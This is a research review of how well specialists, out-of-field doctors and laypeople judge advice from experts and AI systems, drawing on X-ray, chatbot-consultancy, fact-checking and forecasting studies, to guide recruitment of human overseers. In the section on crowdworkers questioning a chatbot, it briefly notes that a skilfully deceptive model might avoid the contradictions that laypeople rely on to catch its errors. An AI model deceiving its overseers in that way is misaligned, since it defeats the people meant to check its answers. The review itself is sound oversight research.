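Forecasters in these studies worked without an adviser. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people judge advice, which is closer to an overseer's job. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history, a description of the findings and a proposed diagnosis. Each doctor saw six correct diagnoses and two wrong ones, and the researchers wrote plausible findings to support the wrong ones. They told some doctors that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, but human experts had prepared all of it.

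The doctors could accept a diagnosis, accept it with a slight change, or reject it and propose another. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis counted as correct whatever the doctor proposed instead, so the score measured whether doctors caught the error.

| Result | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Got all eight cases right | 13% | 4% |
| Got at most four right | 3% | 28% |
| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 42% |
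| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28% | 17% |

Everyone else rejected one of the two wrong diagnoses, so the radiologists, who were the specialists, accepted about 50% of the wrong advice and the other doctors about 62%.

Besides trusting the advice too much, some of the other doctors rejected correct advice. A doctor who accepted all of it would have got six of the eight cases right, or 75%, so the 28% who got at most four right must each have rejected at least two correct diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues report that accuracy was higher with correct advice than with wrong advice, by 37.5% for the other doctors and 40.1% for radiologists. If these figures are percentage points, radiologists averaged about 80% over the eight cases and the other doctors about 66%, which is less than they would have scored by accepting all the advice.

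Ratings by the doctors who weren't radiologists also suggest that they had trouble telling good advice from bad. On a seven-point scale, they rated wrong advice only 0.4 points lower than correct advice, while radiologists rated it about one point lower. The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect accuracy in either group, although radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI.

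The other doctors may not have learned where to look on some of the X-rays. Two of the cases depended on known blind spots, at the top of the lungs and behind the heart, where people often miss signs of disease. Wrong advice was especially harmful in those cases. A doctor can know a lot about lungs without having learned to check these spots, and general reasoning skill would not tell them to.

These doctors are an imperfect substitute for out-of-field PhDs. They often look at chest X-rays in their own work, so they are much closer to the subject than a physicist would be. They also had less experience on average, 3.8 years for those in internal medicine and 6.0 for those in emergency medicine, compared with 7.2 for the radiologists. More experienced radiologists were more accurate, so some of the gap between the groups may come from years of practice. Because the study had no laypeople,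 it can't show how much a medical degree helps someone judge a radiologist's claims.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) also reports a second experiment, which tested whether marking the relevant area on the image would help. The analysis covered 222 doctors and six X-rays, all with correct advice. The markings raised the accuracy of doctors from other specialties by 5.7% (p = 0.042), which brought them level with the radiologists. The 3.4% rise in radiologists' accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.120).

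Non-specialists may gain more from seeing where to look, but this experiment is weak evidence that they do. The two gains are similar in size, and we can't conclude that they differ just because only one is statistically significant. More importantly, when all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more will raise their scores. The markings might have helped the doctors check the diagnosis, or they might only have made it more convincing. Gaube and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on advice even when it was wrong.

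### What carries over to another field

Some of what people learn in a doctorate should be useful in other fields. Someone who has designed experiments will look for a control group, someone who has analysed data will ask about sample size, and someone who has written a thesis knows how to check whether later papers have challenged a result. But these skills vary between doctorates. A literary scholar may be excellent at searching archives and have no training in statistics.

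Knowledge of a field's facts and unwritten rules carries over much less. Specialists know which methods often give false results, which laboratories do careful work and which objections their colleagues settled years ago. Much of this never appears in a paper. An outsider with strong general skills may spend an hour on an objection that any specialist would dismiss, or miss one they would raise at once.

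One thing the outsider lacks is what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call interactional expertise, the ability to talk about a field's work as its practitioners do. They distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do that work. Collins acquired interactional expertise by spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves, though he could not have done their research. In a test in the 2000s, he and a physicist in the field answered the same questions in writing, and other specialists could not reliably tell which answers were his.

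Interactional expertise may be close to what an overseer needs, since the overseer has to follow and question an argument without producing the answer. But people get this expertise through long contact with specialists, which a doctorate in another subject does not provide. A chemist who has worked with biologists for ten years may have it in biology, while a chemist who has not may be little better off than an interested layperson. People without doctorates can also acquire it. In the 1980s and 1990s, some AIDS activists without scientific training learned enough to argue with researchers about the design of drug trials.

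### Overconfidence near one's own field

Training could also do harm if it makes people overconfident in subjects they don't know. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it epistemic trespassing when experts pass judgment in a field where they lack expertise. A well-known case is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later promoted large doses of vitamin C against cancer, on evidence that medical researchers found unconvincing. Ballantyne argues that trespassers should usually be much less confident than they are. They may lack both the relevant facts and the knowledge needed to notice that those facts are missing. In an oversight experiment, a trespasser might reject an AI's correct answer because it conflicts with a rule that holds only in their own field.

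This argument describes what can go wrong, but examples like Pauling don't show how often it does. In 2015, the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning tested a related habit, claiming to know things that don't exist. They asked people how much they knew about personal finance, then how familiar they were with a list of financial terms, some of them invented. People who thought they knew more about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers accounted for their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were fake did not remove the pattern. In another experiment, making people feel more knowledgeable about geography led them to claim to know more places that don't exist.

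These participants rated their own knowledge, and the researchers did not compare PhDs with laypeople. A doctorate would lead people to overclaim in other subjects only if it made them feel knowledgeable about those subjects. Participants overclaimed mainly in the subjects they thought they knew, such as biology. If PhDs do the same, a chemist is more likely to overclaim when judging biochemistry, which feels familiar, than when judging medieval history.

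The forecasting studies give mixed evidence on whether experts are overconfident. Tetlock's experts were, but Tetlock and colleagues describe the problem as especially severe when the experts who most disliked leaving a question open made long-range forecasts inside their own field. DellaVigna and Pope asked their academics how many of the 15 predictions would fall within 100 points of the truth. The academics expected about six on average, which was correct. In the X-ray study, both radiologists and other doctors were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, so the doctors working outside their specialty had some sense of their limits, even though many of them followed the wrong advice.

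Researchers could test for overconfidence in an oversight experiment by asking both PhDs and laypeople how likely each of their verdicts is to be right, then comparing their answers with their accuracy. They could also include a few invented technical terms in the pretest. A PhD who claims to recognise these terms may be a worse overseer than a layperson who admits to not knowing them.

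## How well do laypeople check an AI's answers?

*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, reports two experiments from 2025 in which laypeople judged an AI's answers to questions about law, medicine and an invented language. In the first, their accuracy rose after they talked to the AI, but they would have scored higher by accepting everything it told them. In the second, they had web access and much more time, but they still did no better than they would have by accepting everything.

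### Deference as the score to beat

Both experiments used open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it chooses. Participants knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly 75% of the questions, so a participant who always accepted its answer would score 75%. If checking helps, participants who check should score higher than that.

Recchia and colleagues chose open consultancy because a real overseer will often know, or can guess, the AI's answer. When they wrote, they knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which a protocol had beaten open consultancy.

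### Crowdworkers questioning a chatbot

The first experiment recruited 192 people through Prolific. Each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know. The researchers had planned to exclude people with professional experience in medicine or law, but they relaxed this rule because so many people dropped out of the pilot. A few participants may therefore have known some of the answers.

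Participants first estimated how likely each option was to be right. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, and gave a new estimate. They could question it for as long as they liked but couldn't use the web. The instructions included tips from the first sandwiching experiment, such as restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options beforehand, which made no significant difference to their overall accuracy.

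Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but remained significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and they answered 72 of these 192 cases correctly (37.5%). To average 71% overall, they must have answered about 82% of the other questions correctly. Compared with always accepting the model's answers, they gained about 9 points by rejecting wrong answers and lost about 13 by rejecting right ones. The doctors in the X-ray study who weren't radiologists had the same problem.

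Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. After the conversation, the odds they gave the model's answer were about 4.5 times as high as before when it was right. They also became more confident on average when it was wrong, with odds 2.2 times as high as before.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants ended up right although the model had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to arguing for the correct option, so the participant only had to follow it. In another 12, the participant had picked the right option by mistake, looked the answer up, already known it or learned nothing useful. In the other 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it said, or both. By this count, laypeople caught about one wrong answer in five through their own questioning.

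Even this may overstate how well they would do with a better model. Looking for contradictions works on a confused model, but one that is consistently wrong or skilfully deceptive may not contradict itself.

### Freelancers with web access

The second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK through Upwork. All had completed a short version of the task, and the researchers had judged them prompt, committed and cooperative. The vetting had limits, since the rules allowed participants to pass the work on to someone else and at least one did.

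Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read a fixed answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave a second estimate. Then they searched the web for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding other AI tools, and gave a final estimate. The researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find them by pasting them into a search engine.

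Half the freelancers also received six research questions per problem, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. They averaged 73% and the others averaged 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by always accepting GPT-4's answer. For the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought that only 28 of the 72 research questions were likely to point a non-expert towards the right answer.

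Web research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened later in the experiment, when participants earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. GPT-4 might state a real rule of contract law but apply it to a case the rule doesn't cover. A freelancer who looks up the rule will find that it exists, and may take this as support for the whole answer.

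Another possible explanation is that GPT-4, which learned largely from web text, makes mistakes that reading web pages could also lead people to make. A careful person with no prior opinion might then search for 20 minutes and come to believe the same wrong answer. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to do the research before seeing the AI's answer.

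### Ten people without the AI's answer

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people who answered the same 48 questions using web search alone. They averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%, lower than almost everyone in it.

The average of such a small group is imprecise. The ten scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 64% to 82%. For people like these, web search alone could therefore be clearly worse or clearly better than GPT-4's answers. The researchers also didn't assign people to this group at random, so its members may have differed from the other freelancers from the start.

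The spread of the scores is more informative. If all ten people had been equally good at the task, luck on 48 questions would have produced a standard deviation of at most about 6 points. It was twice that, so some of them were almost certainly better than others. In the main experiment, the standard deviations were only 4 and 6 points. Widespread deference would explain the smaller spread, because people who adopt the same answers get the same score.

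The two high scores suggest that some people outside these fields can answer such questions well with only a search engine. Luck probably helped both scorers a little. By the formula for regression to the mean, the person who scored 89.6% could expect about 85% on a new set of similar questions, still well above GPT-4's score. However, the researchers published professional backgrounds only for the 116 participants as a group, so either high scorer may have worked in law or medicine.

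GPT-4's answers may have held the other good researchers back, but we can't conclude this from ten people who weren't randomly assigned. If the answers did hold them back, showing an overseer the AI's answer first would waste the skill of the best people in the pool. It would be easy to test whether seeing the answer first does harm by giving half of a larger group the AI's answer only after they had done their own research.

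### Why the two pools can't be compared

The freelancers scored two or three points higher than the crowdworkers, and they had more vetting, pay and time. But the two experiments also differed in almost every other way.

| | Prolific crowdworkers | Upwork freelancers |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Approval rating of at least 97%, plus checks on time spent and understanding of the instructions | A short version of the task, which the researchers assessed |
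| Pay | £18.16 for a session of about 65 minutes | $17.50 per question, with extra for written reasoning or, later, for correct answers |
| Typical time per question | 7 minutes | About 20 minutes of research |
| Tools | Conversation with the AI, no web | A fixed answer from the AI, then the web |
| AI model | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Questions per person | 4 | 48 |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI's answer | 55% | Slightly above 50% |
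| Final accuracy | 71% | 73% and 74% |
| Accuracy of the AI | 75% | 75% |

Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the scores. Twenty minutes on the web should help, but GPT-4's mistakes were probably harder to spot than GPT-3.5's. The questions also differed. The Lojban questions, for instance, asked which sentence was grammatical in the first experiment and which translation was better in the second.

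A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. The crowdworkers could have gained four points by never disagreeing with the AI, so the freelancers may have scored higher because they deferred more. To find out which pool judges better, researchers would have to give both the same questions, model, tools, time and pay, and report accuracy separately for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong.

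Bonuses for doing well may matter little once people have agreed to take part. In the first experiment, half the crowdworkers knew they could earn £6 if an AI became more accurate by imitating their way of questioning, but this had no significant effect on their accuracy. In the second, freelancers who joined after the $15 bonus began did about as well as those who joined earlier, although the instructions had also changed. A higher basic rate could still matter by attracting different people.

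### Checking facts with AI assistance

A third set of experiments, from Google DeepMind, gave laypeople a narrower job. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, DeepMind researcher Sophie Bridgers describes the set-up as a form of sandwiching. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

The raters came from Prolific and had passed a screen for general competency, but not for skill at checking facts. Each rater saw one sentence at a time from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users, and used the web to decide whether it was accurate. The researchers counted the majority verdict of three people with special training in fact-checking as correct. On 1,918 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine.

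Since the AI was better overall, Jain and colleagues looked for cases where people could still help. They ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on.

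They then tested whether the AI could help people with these difficult sentences. New groups of about 70 raters saw different parts of the AI's work, and another group saw none of it. The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
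| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure in the table is an estimate from the other two in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict tended to follow the verdict whether it was right or wrong, so they mostly lost on the sentences it got wrong what they gained on the ones it got right. Raters who saw only the evidence had to reach their own conclusion. They did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

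Evidence was the only one of nine kinds of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons, there is up to a 37% chance of at least one significant result even if none of the assistance works. Extra time probably doesn't explain the gain. Raters with any kind of assistance worked more slowly, but the slowest, who saw only the search results without the selected quotations, were hardly more accurate than raters with no help.

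In a follow-up, 264 raters with the same kind of evidence averaged 75.1% on the difficult sentences. Combining their majority vote with the AI's more confident verdicts gave 91.3% overall, compared with 89.3% for unassisted raters in the first round. But many of these raters may have done the task before, and practice mattered a lot. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool averaged 74.1% on the difficult sentences, almost as high as the follow-up group with evidence. Their accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of the weaker raters may also have stopped taking part.

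The evidence no longer helped these more experienced raters, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A researcher who tests a protocol on newcomers could therefore find a benefit that disappears after a few hours of practice. If out-of-field PhDs start with better research skills, they may resemble the experienced raters and gain less from the same help, although nobody compared them in these experiments.

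### Laypeople and specialists rating the same answers

In two studies from 2026, laypeople and specialists evaluated the same AI responses. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to 30 medical questions that people had posted on Reddit. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The doctors saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three about equally.

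The two groups answered different questions, so this may not mean that laypeople miss differences in medical quality. The doctors rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how trustworthy, understandable and easy to act on the answers were. A less complete answer can be just as easy to understand. The doctors also flagged almost no invented facts, so the laypeople had few serious errors to catch. The lay group was small and well educated. Half were studying for a bachelor's degree, and the rest already had degrees, up to a PhD.

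*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by giving both groups versions of the same checklist. The study examined emotional support from GPT-5.6, a 2026 OpenAI model. Among other things, raters looked for endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or their moral judgment of other people. A reply can comfort someone after a quarrel without agreeing that the other person was to blame.

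The laypeople were 94 American adults from Prolific, about three of whom rated each reply. The specialists were two people with clinical training from a university counselling programme. Both specialists agreed that endorsement was present in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters spotted 18 of these (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The laypeople were better at recognising attempts to soothe the user, spotting 86% of those both specialists had marked. They rated replies in the style of a friend and of a therapist as about equally helpful, although the friendly replies contained more endorsement.

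The specialists themselves often disagreed about endorsement. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.80 for soothing but only 0.40 for endorsement. Chi and colleagues counted an instance as present only if both specialists had marked it, so the laypeople missed 40% of the cases that were clear enough for the specialists to agree on. But the laypeople's 60% can't be compared with a specialist score, because the specialists' own judgments served as the answer key. A third specialist, scored against the same key, might also have missed some of the 30 cases. Comparing the scores of laypeople, a third specialist and an out-of-field PhD on this test would show how much of the laypeople's difficulty comes from a lack of clinical training.

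## Do education, numeracy and reasoning style predict who judges well?

In most of the pools described so far, some people judged much better than others. If a short test could identify good judges in advance, researchers could hire them from either group, and the choice between PhDs and laypeople would matter less. Numeracy and cognitive reflection are the most promising traits to test for. Education has less support as a predictor in its own right. Very little of the evidence on any of these traits comes from people judging an AI's arguments.

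### Four tests after a chatbot experiment

The most direct data come from the first experiment in *Confirmation bias*, in which 192 crowdworkers questioned a chatbot about law, medicine and Lojban. They then took four tests without the AI's help, and the researchers compared the results with each person's accuracy on the main task.

| Test | Sample item | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
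| Numeracy | A choir has 100 men and 400 women. Of the town's other 500 people, 300 are men. How likely is a random man to be in the choir? (25%) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Syllogisms | All desserts are sweet, and cakes are sweet. Does it follow that cakes are desserts? (No) | 0.15 (p = 0.04) |
| Cognitive reflection | A farmer had 15 sheep and all but 8 died. How many are left? (8) | Not significant (p = 0.37) |
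| Planning puzzle | Put a list of moves in order, so that a character crosses a grid and collects stars without being seen by two medusas | Not significant (p = 0.36) |

The syllogism test seems closest to an overseer's job, because a judge reading an AI's argument also has to assess the reasoning separately from the plausibility of the conclusion. Some of the test's conclusions are believable but don't follow from the premises, like the one about cakes. Others are false but do follow. For example, if everything that flies has lungs and airplanes have no lungs, then airplanes don't fly.

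Even so, numeracy had the highest correlation, though it was weak. A correlation of 0.25 means that numeracy accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy (0.25 squared). With 192 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.38. The result for syllogisms is less certain, because its p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for the four tests. The results also don't rule out a role for cognitive reflection, whose true correlation with accuracy could be as high as about 0.2.

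Numeracy was not a significant predictor in the researchers' fuller statistical models, which also accounted for the topic, the question and the person. Adding numeracy and syllogism scores to simpler models didn't reveal an effect either. But these models don't directly test the correlation. The fuller models of accuracy failed to converge, meaning the software could not settle on an estimate. The ones that did converge predicted the probabilities people gave instead of their accuracy, and some combined estimates from before and after the conversation. Combining them could hide an effect, because numeracy might help someone question a chatbot without helping them guess the answer beforehand.

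If the correlation is real, numerate people may have scored higher because they deferred more to the AI rather than because they judged better. Always accepting the AI's answer would have given a score four points above the average, and numerate people may have realised that following a source that is usually right beats guessing. The correlation on the questions the AI got wrong would help to settle this, but *Confirmation bias* doesn't report it.

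Effort could also explain part of the correlation. The tests came after about 47 minutes of instructions and questions, and people who were still working carefully by then had probably worked carefully on the main task too.

### Too few questions per person

A score on four questions is a poor measure of how well someone judges. Its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people, is bound to be low. Luck accounts for the rest, and it weakens the correlation between the score and any trait. A standard formula, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, estimates what the correlation would be if luck played no part in the accuracy score:

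corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the accuracy score)

*Confirmation bias* doesn't give the reliability of its four-question scores. If it was 0.3, the corrected correlation between numeracy and accuracy is 0.25 ÷ √0.3, or about 0.46. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumed reliability | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 |
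| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |

A reliability of 0.3 is a plausible but perhaps generous guess. On four questions like these, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 21 points, so a reliability of 0.3 would require people's true accuracy to have a standard deviation of about 13 points. Among the ten freelancers who later answered similar questions without the AI's answers, the standard deviation was about 10 points after removing the effect of luck, which would put the reliability nearer 0.2.

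The correction also increases the uncertainty. With a reliability of 0.3, the range of 0.11 to 0.38 becomes 0.20 to 0.69, so numeracy could be anything from a minor influence to the main difference between good and bad judges.

Under the same assumption, a researcher who hired only the most numerate fifth of these crowdworkers could expect them to be about 9 points more accurate than average. That gain would justify a five-minute test. But if numeracy helped only by making people defer, the gain could not exceed the 4 points they would get by always deferring.

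Asking more questions makes the scores more reliable. If four questions give a reliability of 0.3, then 48 similar questions should give

(12 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 11 × 0.3) = 0.84

because the test is 12 times as long. The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* did ask 48 questions, but most people who saw GPT-4's answers scored about the same, probably because they deferred so often. When judges barely differ in accuracy, no trait can predict which of them will do best.

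To find out which traits matter, researchers therefore need a task on which judges can't score well just by deferring to the AI. Consultancy would work, since a judge who always agrees with the AI scores only 50%.

### Too little variation within a pool

PhDs probably differ less from one another in numeracy than laypeople do. If so, a numeracy test will predict accuracy less well among PhDs, even if numeracy helps them just as much. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and they have a formula for it. Let r be the correlation in a broad pool, and let u be the standard deviation of numeracy in a narrow pool divided by its standard deviation in the broad one. Then:

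correlation in the narrow pool = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

If r is 0.25 and numeracy varies half as much among PhDs as among crowdworkers, the correlation among PhDs is 0.125 ÷ 0.976, or about 0.13. The one-half figure is only an illustration. The formula assumes that a given increase in numeracy raises accuracy by the same amount at every level, and that everything else affecting accuracy varies equally in both pools.

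A correlation that small is hard to detect. A researcher needs about 120 people to have an 80% chance of finding a correlation of 0.25 at the usual significance level, and about 480 to find one of 0.13. An experiment with 50 out-of-field PhDs would probably find no significant effect of numeracy, and a reader might wrongly conclude that numeracy doesn't matter.

Numeracy could still explain why one pool outperforms the other. Suppose each standard deviation of numeracy among crowdworkers adds 6 points to accuracy, and the average PhD is one such standard deviation more numerate than the average crowdworker. The PhDs would then score 6 points higher because of numeracy alone. But a numeracy test would help little in choosing among the PhDs.

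### Work experience and education

In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, the freelancers reported whether they had experience with medicine, law or constructed languages, the subjects of the questions. None of these kinds of experience significantly predicted how much probability they gave to the correct answers (p ≥ 0.26).

Experience in a field may still help people judge questions in that field. The researchers estimated the effect of each kind of experience across all 48 questions, but medical experience should help mainly with the 12 on surgery, and averaging over all 48 would shrink an advantage on those 12 to a quarter of its size. The experiment also included few people with relevant experience, and following GPT-4 would have hidden some of what they knew. Among the 39 people who joined later, native-level English predicted higher probabilities for the correct answers (odds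 ratio 1.37, p = 0.036), but it had no significant effect in the full group.

The researchers also asked about education but left it out of this model, so they don't show whether the many people with postgraduate degrees judged better than the rest.

Self-rated expertise looks no more useful. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that self-reported expertise did not predict accuracy among 369 lay judges.

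Research on juries gives more support to the idea that education predicts who judges well. In 2011, the law professor Valerie Hans and colleagues showed a videotaped mock trial to 480 people from a jury pool. The trial included expert testimony about mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and share with maternal relatives, so a match doesn't identify one person. People with more education and those who had taken more mathematics and science courses understood the evidence better.

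Jurors, like stand-in overseers, have to evaluate technical claims in a field they don't know. But Hans and colleagues measured how well people understood the testimony, and had no correct verdict to compare their decisions with. An overseer who understands an argument may still not notice that it is wrong.

### Telling true news from false

Much more data exist on how well people recognise false news. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined 31 experiments in which 11,561 Americans judged whether headlines were true. On average, they were correct about 68% of the time.

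Accuracy alone can hide a general habit of believing or doubting. Someone who calls every headline false will catch all the false ones without being able to tell them from true ones. Sultan and colleagues therefore estimated whether each trait went with better discrimination between true and false headlines and, separately, whether it went with answering "true" more often.

Education made little difference to discrimination. Its estimated effect was 0.07, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.13, on a scale where the average person's discrimination was 1.19. More educated people were also slightly more inclined to call headlines true. If that tendency carried over to judging an AI's answers, they would accept slightly more wrong ones.

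Cognitive reflection had a much larger effect, 0.66 (interval 0.52 to 0.81). People who scored high on it were better at telling true headlines from false ones and were also more inclined to call headlines false.

PhDs may still be better than other people at spotting falsehoods, despite these results. Sultan and colleagues put all the traits into one model, so they compared education levels among people with the same cognitive reflection score, age and political identity. If people with doctorates tend to score higher on cognitive reflection, a pool of PhDs would still judge headlines better on average. That advantage would come from the way they think, which researchers can also test for in people without doctorates. The model also treats education as a range of levels up to graduate degrees, so it doesn't separate doctorates from other graduate degrees.

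The strong effect of cognitive reflection seems to conflict with the chatbot experiment, which found none. Part of the explanation may be that researchers use different tests. In the best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5. Solving it takes some arithmetic as well as a willingness to question the first answer that comes to mind. The chatbot experiment used a newer test, with items like the one about sheep, that psychologists designed to depend less on mathematical skill. If arithmetic skill was part of what predicted success with headlines, that could explain why the chatbot experiment found a link with numeracy but not with the newer test. Sultan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly what cognitive reflection tests measure.

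Participants were more likely to believe headlines that suited their politics, and this tendency was slightly stronger among those with high cognitive reflection scores. One explanation is that good reasoners are also good at finding reasons to believe what they want to believe. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect was small and some large studies have not found it. If the effect is real, a clever overseer who already trusts an AI may be especially good at explaining away its mistakes.

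Two other results bear on recruitment. Older people discriminated better than younger ones (0.38), although older people who take part in online studies may be unusually comfortable with the internet. If the age difference also held in AI oversight, doctoral students would be at a disadvantage compared with older laypeople. Mechanical Turk workers also discriminated better than people recruited through Lucid, another source of survey participants (0.60). Sultan and colleagues suggest that people on the two sites may differ in how carefully they work or how experienced they are with such tasks. The experiments on each site may also have differed in other ways, but two studies of "laypeople" can evidently end up with quite different judges.

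People's existing beliefs about a subject may also matter. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, belief in pseudoscience was the trait most closely linked to how well people told true health claims from false ones, though its effect was modest. A layperson judging an AI's medical advice may have firm but mistaken views about medicine, and a test of general reasoning would not reveal them.

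### Open-minded thinking

Psychologists usually expect actively open-minded people to judge better because they look for evidence against their own views. To measure this trait, psychologists ask people how much they agree with statements, such as that people should consider evidence that conflicts with their beliefs. Because people rate themselves, their scores reflect what they think good reasoning is, and perhaps how they want to appear, as much as how they reason.

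Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite of the usual pattern. They asked 214 people from Prolific to review five pieces of writing by an AI, each with the plan the AI had followed. The writing tasks included summarising a news article and analysing product reviews. The researchers had planted an error, such as a missing step, in three of the plans, and each error carried over into the finished text. They counted a participant as accurate on a task if he or she identified the error in written feedback, or correctly found none.

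In the study's statistical model, people with higher scores for open-minded thinking had lower odds of being accurate (odds ratio 0.72, 95% interval 0.60 to 0.86). An odds ratio of 0.72 would lower a 50% chance of being right to about 42%.

However, the model may have the direction of the effects backwards. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions meant to make them think critically about the plan. One group identified the AI's assumptions, another imagined a step going wrong, a third did both and a fourth did neither. In the raw data, the group that identified assumptions was the most accurate, followed by the group that did both, the group that did neither and the group that imagined a step going wrong. The model puts the four groups in the reverse order, with adjusted accuracy of 33%, 42%, 52% and 58%. Its adjusted accuracy is also higher on the tasks with errors, where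 raw accuracy was lower.

Adjusting for participants' traits could change the order of the groups, but it is unlikely to reverse that order exactly and also reverse the effect of the tasks. A simpler explanation is that the analysis coded right judgments as wrong and wrong ones as right. If so, the odds ratio for open-minded thinking becomes 1 ÷ 0.72, or 1.39, and a 50% chance of being right rises to about 58%, as psychologists would expect. Until somebody checks the coding, the result is not a good reason to avoid open-minded people as overseers.

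If the reported direction is correct, open-minded people may have been too willing to assume the AI's plan was sound. Or they may have looked harder for faults and objected to the plans without planted errors, and the researchers would have counted those objections as mistakes.

Ghosh and colleagues also asked participants how ready the AI's work was to use, before and after the questions about the plan. People who scored higher for open-minded thinking were less likely to change their rating (odds ratio 0.60), even though the trait is supposed to involve changing one's mind. They may have examined the work more carefully the first time. How often a judge changes their mind is therefore a poor measure of how well they weigh evidence.

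The same participants rated how much they enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. Its link with accuracy was not statistically significant. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* cites research on false news in which need for cognition likewise has little consistent effect once researchers account for cognitive ability.

### Traits of accurate forecasters

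In the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, more open-minded thinkers did show better judgment. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. With about 200 forecasts per person, luck affected the scores far less than in the chatbot experiment.

Before the tournament, participants spent about two hours taking tests. Those who later forecast well had higher cognitive ability, knew more about politics and were more open-minded. In another account of the research, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues report that better forecasters scored higher on tests of cognitive reflection and numeracy.

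Participants needed at least a bachelor's degree, and 64% had some postgraduate training. Having such similar participants should have weakened the correlations, so it is more impressive that the tests still distinguished better forecasters from worse ones. This pool is the closest to a group of PhDs among the trait studies described here, so the result suggests that researchers who hire PhDs should test them too.

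The tournament also shows why knowledge and reasoning are hard to separate. One question asked whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011. A forecaster who read that most members were in favour might have expected a quick vote, unless they also knew that members of the Security Council had ways to delay one. Another question asked whether the price of oil would rise above $115 a barrel by a certain date. Numerate forecasters could work out how far the price had to rise and consider how often prices move that much. Stand-in overseers lack specialist knowledge by design, so the reasoning tests are more relevant to choosing them than the test of political knowledge.

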